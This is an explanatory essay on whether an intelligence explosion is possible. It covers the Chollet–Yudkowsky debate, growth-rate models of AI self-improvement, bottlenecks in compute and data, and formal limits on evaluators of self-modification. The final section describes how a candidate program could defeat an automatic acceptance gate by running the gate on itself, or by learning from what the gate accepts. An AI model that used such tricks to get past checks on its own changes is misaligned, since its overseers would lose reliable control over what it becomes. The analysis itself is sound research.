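François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the Keras software library, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible because intelligence is always part of a larger system. On his view, a brain works only together with a particular body, environment and upbringing, so improving the brain alone gains little, much as speeding up the conveyor belt alone doesn't raise a factory's output. Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

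Chollet claimed that general intelligence does not exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a coin that has come up heads 150 times and tails 75 times. A sensible observer would give heads a probability of about two-thirds on the next toss. If every possible sequence of tosses were equally likely, past tosses would be no help in predicting the next one. But the real world contains biased coins and many other regularities, so some methods work better across a very wide range of problems. This reply succeeds because the proportionality thesis is about systems in the actual world.

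Chollet's evidence from human lives is harder to dismiss. Children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human abilities, and people with extremely high IQs don't take over the world. He argued that if the brain mattered most, their achievements would be as exceptional as their scores. Yudkowsky answered that human brains differ very little. Someone who had studied only how brilliant chimpanzees differ from average ones would never have predicted that a related species would walk on the Moon.

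He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. After three days it surpassed human players, who had built up their knowledge of the game over many generations. This shows that a machine can sometimes do without human culture. Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because its rules are exact and the winner of each game is certain. An AI researcher has to run experiments that take time and computing power, and may misread the results.

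Chalmers gave a more direct answer in 2012 to critics who stressed embodiment and culture. He argued that if intelligence requires a body and a society, designers can give an AI a robot body and put it among other intelligent systems. Language models have since acquired a large part of the culture that an isolated child lacks by learning from enormous amounts of human writing, without a robot body.

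Chollet argued that it takes a whole civilisation to create AI, and that a single AI will be no more able than a single person to create something better than itself. Yudkowsky countered that the chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of players who chose their moves together in an online forum. One game of chess is weak evidence about engineering, where large teams regularly build what no individual could. But developers can run many copies of an AI, so the relevant comparison may be between a civilisation and a large group of AI systems.

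Chollet went furthest, writing that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster and they could still use computers. He guessed that progress might speed up only fiftyfold, because experiments would hold the researchers back. A fiftyfold speedup would contradict Chollet, but it would be far smaller than the increase in thinking speed. Neither man had measurements to support his position.

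Chollet's argument therefore weakens the claim that a better brain alone would be enough. It doesn't refute the positive-feedback premise, because an AI's tools, data and surroundings can improve along with it. He expected civilisation to keep using AI to make better AI, as part of a long-running loop. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mostly about how much faster that loop can go.

### The lack of an agreed scale

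"Proportionate" has a clear meaning only on a scale where ratios make sense. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50. IQ scores have the same problem. They compare people with the rest of the population, so a score of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 70.

Chalmers acknowledged that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricted it to measures that agree well enough with our intuitions for "far greater than human intelligence" to mean something. A reviewer published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ and AI++ in a talk. His paper does define them, but a phrase like "as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse"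 makes sense only if one scale covers both mice and people.

Researchers have not agreed on a scale for measuring intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) mentions a 1986 survey in which two dozen prominent psychologists all defined intelligence somewhat differently, and a 2007 paper that condensed some 70 definitions into one. He separates skill at particular tasks from the ability to acquire new skills, and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. With enough training data, he argues, developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at one task without making it better at learning others.

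Whether an intelligence explosion has occurred can depend on how intelligence is defined. Suppose a company doubles its system's performance at many tasks by training it on far more data, while the system learns no more efficiently than before. Its intelligence has risen by a definition based on performance, but not by Chollet's. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a definition based on performance may be so loose that existing systems already meet it, and that Chollet's approach, which relies on a set of abstract puzzles, may measure little more than aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

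The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devised would be too centred on human abilities. Chalmers replied that it would still capture something people care about, so an explosion on that measure would matter. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't provide the measure. Thorstad, who is willing to grant the concept of general intelligence, discusses the claim that AI has become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He asks what notion of intelligence could make that claim both true and useful to the argument. Until someone specifies a measure, the proportionality thesis is too vague to be true or false.

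### Skill at improving AI

Walsh thinks one of the strongest arguments against the Singularity is that intelligence at a task is different from the ability to improve that intelligence. By 2016, deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had greatly improved speech recognition, but better speech recognition had not improved deep learning, which advanced through the work of human researchers. People, too, find it much easier to improve at a particular task than to improve at learning in general. Average performance on IQ tests rose over the last century, but only by about three points a decade.

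Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligent system is by definition better than people in every field, including AI research. Like Good's definition, this guarantees the skill only by stipulating it. Even a system better than every human researcher might be unable to improve itself further. Yampolskiy seems to see this, and calls Walsh's objection probably the strongest of the six he discusses.

Chalmers had already offered a way to answer it by restating his argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument requires only some ability, G, such that a system with more of G can create systems with proportionately more of G. He suggests programming as a candidate for G. If people can write a program that programs better than they do, that program may be able to write a still better one. For the result to matter, gains in G must also lead to gains in some other ability that people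 care about, H, such as scientific reasoning. The link can be indirect, so better programmers need not be better scientists themselves if they can create systems that are.

This version has two advantages. It requires measuring only a specific skill, not general intelligence, and it doesn't depend on systems like Deep Blue being useful for AI research. A narrow system could contribute a great deal. Ord mentions a 2022 system that found more efficient ways to multiply matrices, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's computation. He also lists AI systems that write code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. Walsh's remark that advances in deep learning had not fed back into deep learning was reasonable in 2016, but it no longer holds in general.

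But AI research takes many skills, and a system may have only some of them. In the economic model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the long-run growth of research capacity depends on whichever is slower, the growth of effective compute or the decline in the share of research tasks that only people can do. Effective compute counts both the amount of processing power and how efficiently software uses it. If AI keeps getting better at writing code but never learns to choose which experiments are worth running, the need for people to make those choices eventually holds back the whole process.

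Walsh's distinction refutes the claim that any gain in intelligence brings a gain in the power to improve intelligence, but not Chalmers's narrower claim that some ability people can build into machines has this effect. The narrower claim needs evidence from AI research, because an argument of this form can easily prove too much. Chalmers recalls a parody suggested by a teacher in Berkeley, which defines a superteacher as someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

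Nobody expects teaching to improve explosively, with each generation of teachers producing a much better one. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain would soon reduce the gains. A designer of AI can change the machine's "brain" as well as what it learns, but this removes only the second obstacle. To show that the ability to design AI, unlike the ability to teach, grows in proportion to intelligence, researchers would have to compare successive systems at the work of improving AI and find that each is better at it by at least as large a factor as it is better overall.

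## Whether successive gains compound or fade

A machine could keep improving itself forever and still improve only by a limited amount. In Walsh's example, a system starts at 1 and first gains ½. Each generation then gains half as much as the one before, so the system never gets past 2.

Shrinking gains can still add up without limit. If the gains are ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the third takes the system past 2, and it eventually passes every other level too, although it needs more than 12,000 improvements to reach 10. Whether there is a limit depends on how quickly the gains shrink, and Walsh offers his halving only as an illustration. His evidence is that AI researchers have usually made easy gains at first and then run into great difficulties, which he thinks helps explain the field's early overoptimism. This may be true of many individual methods, but we can't tell from it how quickly gains shrink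 across the whole field.

Walsh also quotes a 2011 article by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves. They argued that the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need to go further. Allen called this the "complexity brake" and expected it to slow progress towards understanding cognition. AI could then become steadily better at research while progress slowed, because the problems were getting harder even faster. Walsh mentions theoretical physics as a field where some people think this is happening.

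The brake applies most directly to the science of the mind, which neural network developers largely bypassed. But AI research may have its own brake. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay that still relies on Allen's argument, predicts that companies will see more loss and repetition as they apply more compute and AI agents to a problem.

### The returns exponent

Researchers often compare these possibilities with a single equation, which Ord takes as his starting point:

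dA/dt = kA^r

A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, and the constant k sets the time scale. The returns exponent, r, determines how much faster A grows when A is larger. Doubling A makes it grow twice as fast if r is 1, about 1.4 times as fast if r is 0.5, and about 2.8 times as fast if r is 1.5.

If A starts at 1 and k is 1, the solution is A = (1 + t/2)² when r is 0.5, A = e^t when r is 1, and A = 1/(1 − t/2)² when r is 1.5.

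| r | A at t = 1 | A at t = 1.9 | Length of the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | 0.59, 0.41, 0.29 |

When r is 1.5, the formula divides by zero at t = 2, so the curve has a vertical asymptote there. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. When r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's example of AI designers who keep doubling their own speed.

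With r at 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last, but A still grows without limit and reaches 100 at t = 18. Nothing in the equation can stop growth altogether, so a ceiling like the one in Walsh's series has to be added to the model, whatever the value of r.

### Harder ideas and more researchers

Thorstad gives several reasons to expect the gains to fade, among them that good ideas get harder to find, that bottlenecks hold up the process, and that resources are limited. Economists have studied the first of these for decades, and many models of AI progress use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

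dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to go twice as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this stepping on toes. The exponent β, which is greater than 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, an effect economists call fishing out.

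If the number of researchers stays the same, r is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so progress fades. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research.

AI could change this by making the number of researchers depend on the technology itself. Suppose A measures how efficiently AI software uses computer chips, and AI does all the research. Doubling A then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA, where C is the amount of compute. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

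dA/dt = δC^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, this is the simple growth model with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when λ is greater than β, that is, when the extra researchers more than make up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

For example, let λ be 0.6. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which by itself makes research about 1.5 times as fast. If β is 0.4, the greater difficulty of finding new ideas cuts that speed by about a quarter, so the percentage growth rate rises by 15% and r is 1.2. If β is 0.8, it cuts the speed by more than two-fifths, so the growth rate falls by 13% and r is 0.8.

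Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined such a loop in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation. They disagree with Thorstad less than it might appear, because according to Cunningham and colleagues, Eth and Davidson's estimates also imply that software progress would not accelerate without some further feedback. Evidence that ideas get harder to find shows only that β is greater than 0. To show that the gains would fade after AI took over the research, Thorstad would need evidence that β is greater than λ.

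Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses a different model, Nick Bostrom's, to show how growth could fade. In that model, intelligence grows at a speed equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in step with intelligence and resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. If resistance rises too, growth becomes linear. For example, if intelligence I grows at a speed of (I + 1)/(0.1I + 1), the speed is 1.8 when I is 1, 5.5 when it is 10, and 9.2 when it is 100, but it never exceeds 10. Benthall expects resistance to rise because a system would make the easy discoveries first, though he accepts that this doesn't rule out an explosion.

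Ord points out that all the versions based on L = CA describe an explosion in efficiency, or in the amount of AI labour, rather than in intelligence, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He thinks this may make the model a lower bound, since AI could also work on its own intelligence whenever that was more useful.

### The time each cycle takes

In the growth model, improvement is continuous, as if AI put every tiny gain to use immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help develop the next one. In his August 2026 paper, Ord shows that this delay makes a vertical asymptote much harder to reach.

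With r at 2 and k at 1, the continuous model has a vertical asymptote at t = 1. Suppose instead that AI improves once a year, each time adding the square of its current capability. It goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 3 million in the fifth year. Capability is still finite on every date, because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity.

Ord proves that growth by repeated cycles has a vertical asymptote if and only if it meets two conditions:

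- The generation times add up to a finite total, even though there are infinitely many of them.
- The gains add up to more than any finite amount.

Solomonoff's example meets the first condition because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on fail it because they shrink towards zero too slowly, so their total grows without limit. Moravec had noticed something similar in his own model. If the tenth generation of machines is ten times as fast as the first, the hundredth a hundred times as fast, and so on, there is no asymptote. If the tenth is instead 100 times as fast and the hundredth 10,000 times, all the generations fit into about 1.64 times the length of the first.

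Larger gains can't produce a vertical asymptote if generation times shrink too slowly, but even gains that dwindle from ½ to ⅓ to ¼ and so on could produce one if the times shrink fast enough. Ord concludes that a strong feedback loop normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote, as in Kurzweil's double exponential.

Suppose no cycle in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month. The first five doublings take as long as before, with the fifth taking about six weeks. The sixth would have taken three weeks, but it and every later doubling now take a month. After four years, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast, and from then on their speed multiplies by 4,096 every year. If the minimum is six months, they are 16 times as fast after four years, and their speed then only quadruples each year. Either minimum prevents infinite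 speed, but whether people have any chance of keeping up depends on how long the minimum is.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between AI generations can be made arbitrarily short. He estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing method would take decades, and that improving the long first stage of a language model's training takes months. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but it would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same. Eth and Davidson considered AI that shortens its successors' training, but Ord notes that they did not claim this could continue indefinitely.

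Ord therefore thinks an explosion might go through several phases. AI progress would be exponential while people do the research, then faster than exponential as machines take over and shorten each cycle. When the cycles can't get any shorter, progress would return to exponential growth at a much higher rate, and finally level off. Even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress every year, which he considers dangerously fast.

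### Ceilings

Ord says growth could level off once silicon chips or neural networks reach their best possible design, or because of gaps in the training data or flaws in the AI that starts the process. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and for a very long time it would have only one star's resources. Walsh adds that intelligence itself might have limits, much as brain size seems to limit how many stable relationships a primate can maintain. He sees no reason to think that people are close to such a limit, but little reason to think it must be far above us.

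Knowing that a ceiling exists therefore settles very little unless we also know how high it is. If r is 1.5 and growth follows the curve until it hits the ceiling, it reaches a ceiling of 400 at t = 1.9 and one of a million at t = 1.998. The second ceiling is 2,500 times as high, but people living through the process would have almost no extra time to adjust to it.

Some measures can go to infinity without anything very dramatic happening. If an AI makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, then one in every 1,000, and eventually none, the average number of tasks between mistakes becomes infinite. Ord thinks a popular measure has a similar weakness. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimates the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans. If that length became infinite, it would mean only that AI never failed at the kinds of tasks METR uses. The same system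 might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

### Whether research labour can replace compute

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and other work that did not go directly into its products. If compute stays fixed, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

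Suppose a company spends a third of its research budget on labour and two-thirds on compute for experiments. AI then multiplies the company's labour by 1,000, while its compute stays the same. How much more research this produces depends on how well labour can replace compute. In the table below, L is labour, E is experimental compute, and both start at 1.

| How well labour replaces compute | Research effort | Result when L = 1,000 and E = 1 |
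|---|---|---|
| Not at all | the smaller of L and E | 1 |
| Poorly | 1/(1/(3L) + 2/(3E)) | 1.5 |
| Fairly well | L^(1/3) × E^(2/3) | 10 |
| Perfectly | L/3 + 2E/3 | 334 |

The same large group of AI researchers could therefore be almost useless or transform the field. The third rule also changes the returns exponent to r = 1 + λ/3 − β, so growth would accelerate only if λ were more than three times β.

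In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which kind of rule applies by looking at how AI companies responded when the price of labour changed relative to that of compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the results as inconclusive.

Nobody knows how large the experiments have to be. If researchers can test ideas on small models, a fixed stock of chips goes further as software becomes more efficient. If an idea's value shows only at full scale, each generation of models needs more compute for testing. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others suggesting that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If that is right, some past progress in algorithms depended on growing compute, and progress would slow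 without it.

AI might also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 1,000 times as efficient. Training still uses slightly more than half the original compute, so overall efficiency hasn't quite doubled. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress accelerates while AI improves the first process and then stalls until it can improve the second.

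Economists usually expect such bottlenecks to matter a great deal. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on how many of its tasks AI performs, how productive AI is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti treat the economy as a chain of "weak links". They estimate that AI will make output only 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion may not be detectable until after 2100. Those estimates are for the whole economy, and AI research might have fewer weak links because so much of it is done on computers.

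Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, made a similar argument in *AGI is still 30 years away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He compares talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance. Besiroglu still expects AI to make the economy grow much faster, but he argues that many other things would have to change along with it.

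Economic growth could in turn relieve a shortage of compute. AI companies can use their revenue to buy more chips, which help them build better AI and earn more revenue. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop alongside the feedback loop within research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the research in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. The paper found that bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as automation spread fast enough.

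This is a good reply to Thorstad's objection about limited resources, because it shows how the resources could grow too. But investors have to pay for the chips and power before the gains arrive, and factories take time to build. Local opposition can also stop construction, and Cunningham and colleagues report that it led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Ord's theorem also implies that the infinity in any such simulation disappears if each trip around the loop takes at least some minimum time.

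### The dispute over data

A lack of data could slow self-improvement even if compute were plentiful. Benthall argues that a system can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately or faster only until it makes no errors and runs as fast as its hardware allows. After that, it needs better hardware or better data, and it can't collect data about the outside world by thinking alone.

In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Davidson predicts that "the market economy will find a way" past this obstacle. AI can already produce some of its own training data in mathematics and coding, where it is easier to check an answer than to find one. Davidson also expects AI researchers to discover methods that need far less data. Teenagers show that such learning is possible, since they need only about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive.

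Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, thinks much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Running a large AI project takes skills such as choosing promising experiments and coordinating dozens of teams, and people learn these largely through experience. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work aloud. He suspects that developers would need months of recordings to begin, that their first attempt would fail, and that such delays would add several years.

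One of the AI companies' suppliers reports a similar shortage. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice environments for training AI, including some that teach models to resist attempts to trick them. He told Transformer that the supply of top experts in such attacks is limited. McIntyre has a commercial interest in treating expertise as scarce, but he sees first-hand what happens when developers try to do without it.

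Reed's objection is about how long each cycle takes, so it supports a minimum generation time more than a limit on intelligence. Davidson has a reasonable answer if AI comes to learn as efficiently as people do. The teenage driver example shows that this is possible, but not how soon anyone will achieve it. Reed doubts that automated researchers would be especially good at finding the fundamentally new methods it would require.

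Researchers interpret the history of AI progress differently. Cunningham and colleagues cite one group that thinks most improvements in algorithms reduce the amount of data needed, which would ease a data shortage. They also cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks most of those improvements came from better data. Some work to improve data, such as removing low-quality text from a training set, may bring a gain only once.

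Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, also argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating "narrow" abilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" abilities, which are useful across the economy. Narrow abilities could accelerate while broad ones did not. For example, AI might optimise its own training faster and faster without becoming better at judging a legal dispute.

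### Estimates of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop without first settling how labour and compute combine. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. In their model, it would if the product of three numbers were greater than 1:

1. The return to research, which compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort.
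2. The increase in research effort when AI becomes more capable.
3. The increase in AI capability when algorithms become more efficient.

They put the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. In Jones's notation, this number is λ/β, so a value of 1 is the boundary between fading and accelerating growth. For the third number, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI. Multiplying a model's training compute by about 2.7 has typically added 6.5 points, and they assume an equal gain in efficiency does the same. The loop would therefore sustain itself if each point on the index raised research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

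To see how close AI has come to the 15% threshold, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. If they got no benefit from AI at the start, their productivity rose by about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

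The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the benefit, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The same calculation with those figures gives 2% to 4% per point, which would make the loop about four to seven times too weak. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, put the shortfall at five to ten times in a September 2026 essay. He points out that OpenAI's models needed human help with 14% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Part of the gap between his estimate and the 9% may come from different weighting of engineers' self-reports.

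The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on a disputed estimate of how quickly algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times for the whole development process. With the higher figure, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. The observed 9% would exceed that, reversing the conclusion. With the estimate of 1.5 times a year for small models, the threshold rises to about 42%.

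Research effort may also be growing faster than the paper assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower the estimated return to research and raise the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

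The loop is probably getting stronger as well. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the earliest models barely helped researchers. A loop that is too weak this year could be strong enough later, or it could weaken again after AI has made the easiest improvements.

### Why a finite record cannot settle the question

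Small differences in r can have enormous effects that take a long time to appear. Suppose three systems start at A = 1 with k = 1, and their values of r are 0.9, 1 and 1.1.

| r | A at t = 1 | A at t = 9.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | about 970 |
| 1 | 2.7 | about 20,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 100 billion billion |

At t = 1, the three results differ by only about 5%, too little for most AI tests to detect reliably. The third system's curve goes to infinity at t = 10.

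Even perfect measurements would not solve the problem. Imagine two companies whose AI grows exactly as the model predicts for r = 1.5 until A reaches 400. One then stays on that curve, while the other runs short of training data and its r drops to 0.5. Nobody could tell the two apart from measurements taken before that point. Ord points out more generally that a vertical asymptote depends on how growth behaves at every future level of capability, and past data cover only the levels that AI has already reached.

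Accelerating progress can also look more explosive than it is. Ord describes AI that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continued, growth would be faster than any exponential but would have no vertical asymptote. Similarly, a temporary slowdown does not prove that gains will fade, because later cycles could be faster.

The historical record also mixes the effects of feedback with those of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train AI has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement that extra compute can't explain, so an error in measuring compute also distorts that estimate. Recent evidence has the same problem. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, when METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress on well-specified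 tasks had roughly doubled in speed, critics replied that its spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster.

Better data could still narrow the range of plausible answers. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would show whether cycles are getting shorter and whether they are approaching a minimum length. Cunningham and colleagues propose testing how well labour replaces compute by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

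## Whether a system can tell real improvements from apparent ones

Estimates of the loop's strength treat a higher test score as a real gain, so their accuracy depends on the tests. An evaluator can keep a change that doesn't help or reject one that would have helped. Theorists have asked whether any evaluator could avoid both mistakes. More recently, researchers have built AI systems that improve themselves or other AI systems, and the results give some idea of how well evaluators work in practice.

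### Proof as the evaluator

The strictest way to evaluate a change is to keep it only after proving that it helps. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a self-improving program that works this way. The program starts with a problem solver, which may be poor, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher uses axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, the environment, and a utility function, which measures how well the program is doing. It searches through possible rewrites of the code together with possible proofs. When it proves that making a rewrite now would bring more utility than leaving the code alone, the program makes that rewrite. A rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

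If the machine leaves its code alone, it can keep searching for a better rewrite. Suppose one rewrite would add 5 units of utility, but further searching would lead to another that adds 8, even after subtracting the utility lost by waiting. Making the first rewrite is then worse than waiting, so the machine will not find a valid proof that it should make that rewrite. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available to it, given its axioms and resources.

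As long as its axioms are true, this machine never wrongly accepts a change, but it misses many improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Even with unlimited computing power, the machine would have to ignore changes whose benefit it couldn't prove, and a real machine would also ignore those whose proofs took too long to find. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry us, because people can't do much without a proof either. This reply is weak because engineers regularly adopt useful changes after testing them, without any proof.

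The axioms are another problem. Proving that a new tool would help a coding agent requires axioms about how the agent's language model will react to the tool. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, point out that a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent in another. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes help. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that proofs about the outside world depend on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical estimates. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a version of Schmidhuber's machine became feasible only when powerful language-model agents appeared, and the Darwin Gödel Machine replaces his proofs with tests.

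### Trusting a successor

A machine that relies on proof has a further difficulty if it builds a successor that will make its own decisions. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013.

Suppose machine A acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. Its task is to build machine B, which follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms. A can't check all of B's decisions in advance, because it can't predict what situations B will face. It needs a general guarantee that any action B proves safe really is safe. But B reasons exactly as A does, so A would have to prove that its own proofs can be trusted.

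Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents this. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it for any logical system Σ at least as powerful as standard arithmetic:

If Σ proves "if X is provable, then X is true", then Σ proves X.

A general guarantee that a system's proofs are correct would have to cover every statement, including "0 = 1". If a machine could prove that any proof of "0 = 1" in its own system would be correct, then by Löb's theorem it could prove that 0 = 1, and its reasoning would be inconsistent. A consistent machine therefore can't prove such a guarantee for a system as strong as its own.

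A can still prove that some weaker systems are trustworthy. But if each machine has to reason from weaker axioms than its predecessor, reasoning power declines with each generation, which is the opposite of an intelligence explosion. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions that avoid this decline. Each is an infinite series of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of reasoning power. A simpler precaution is to let B search for proofs but not act on them. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean barring it from changing some of its own code.

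*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief face the same obstacle and proposes two that avoid it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder version of the problem, in which the successor must be more intelligent than its builder and still be trustworthy. An intelligence explosion would involve this version.

How much this matters depends on whether self-improving AI needs certainty. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that AI's recent successes came from statistical learning, not logic, and the objection has become stronger since 2014. A company that tests its new model and finds it better doesn't need to prove that the model's reasoning is sound, unless a mistake would be irreversible.

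### A limit on automatic evaluators

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a broader result about automatic evaluators. They consider any "gate", a procedure that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed change. Test suites, trained judges and proof checkers can all serve as gates.

The proof uses a simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program, p, stops and outputs 0, so that any candidate that scores 1 is an improvement. A perfect gate would accept every such candidate and reject all the others.

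Suppose someone has built a perfect gate. One can then write a candidate, q, that follows these instructions:

1. Run the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, output 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and the gate has wrongly accepted it. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and the gate has missed an improvement. The gate is therefore wrong about q either way. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code as q does, so no perfect gate can exist.

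A gate can easily avoid false acceptances by rejecting every change, or avoid missing real improvements by accepting every change, but avoiding both mistakes is harder. A gate that requires proof, like Schmidhuber's, makes no false acceptances but misses infinitely many real improvements.

Moser and colleagues also rule out several ways around the result:

- **Picking one improvement from a list.** This seems easier than judging every candidate, but the list might begin with a program that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if not, followed only by copies of p.
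- **Using chance.** Suppose a gate flips coins and is right at least two-thirds of the time about every candidate. Someone could simulate every possible sequence of flips and accept the candidates that the gate accepts at least half the time. This would be a perfect gate, which is impossible.
- **Hiding the gate's code.** This makes a program like q harder to write, but the program still exists, and a proposer can learn about the gate from what it accepts and rejects.

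The theorem does not cover gates that consult a person, because Moser and colleagues don't count a person as a computable procedure. This exemption may not hold if people can simulate a brain, as Chalmers argues, because the same limit would then apply to a simulated committee that always reached a decision. Human review could still help in practice, since a candidate program can't easily run a copy of its reviewers.

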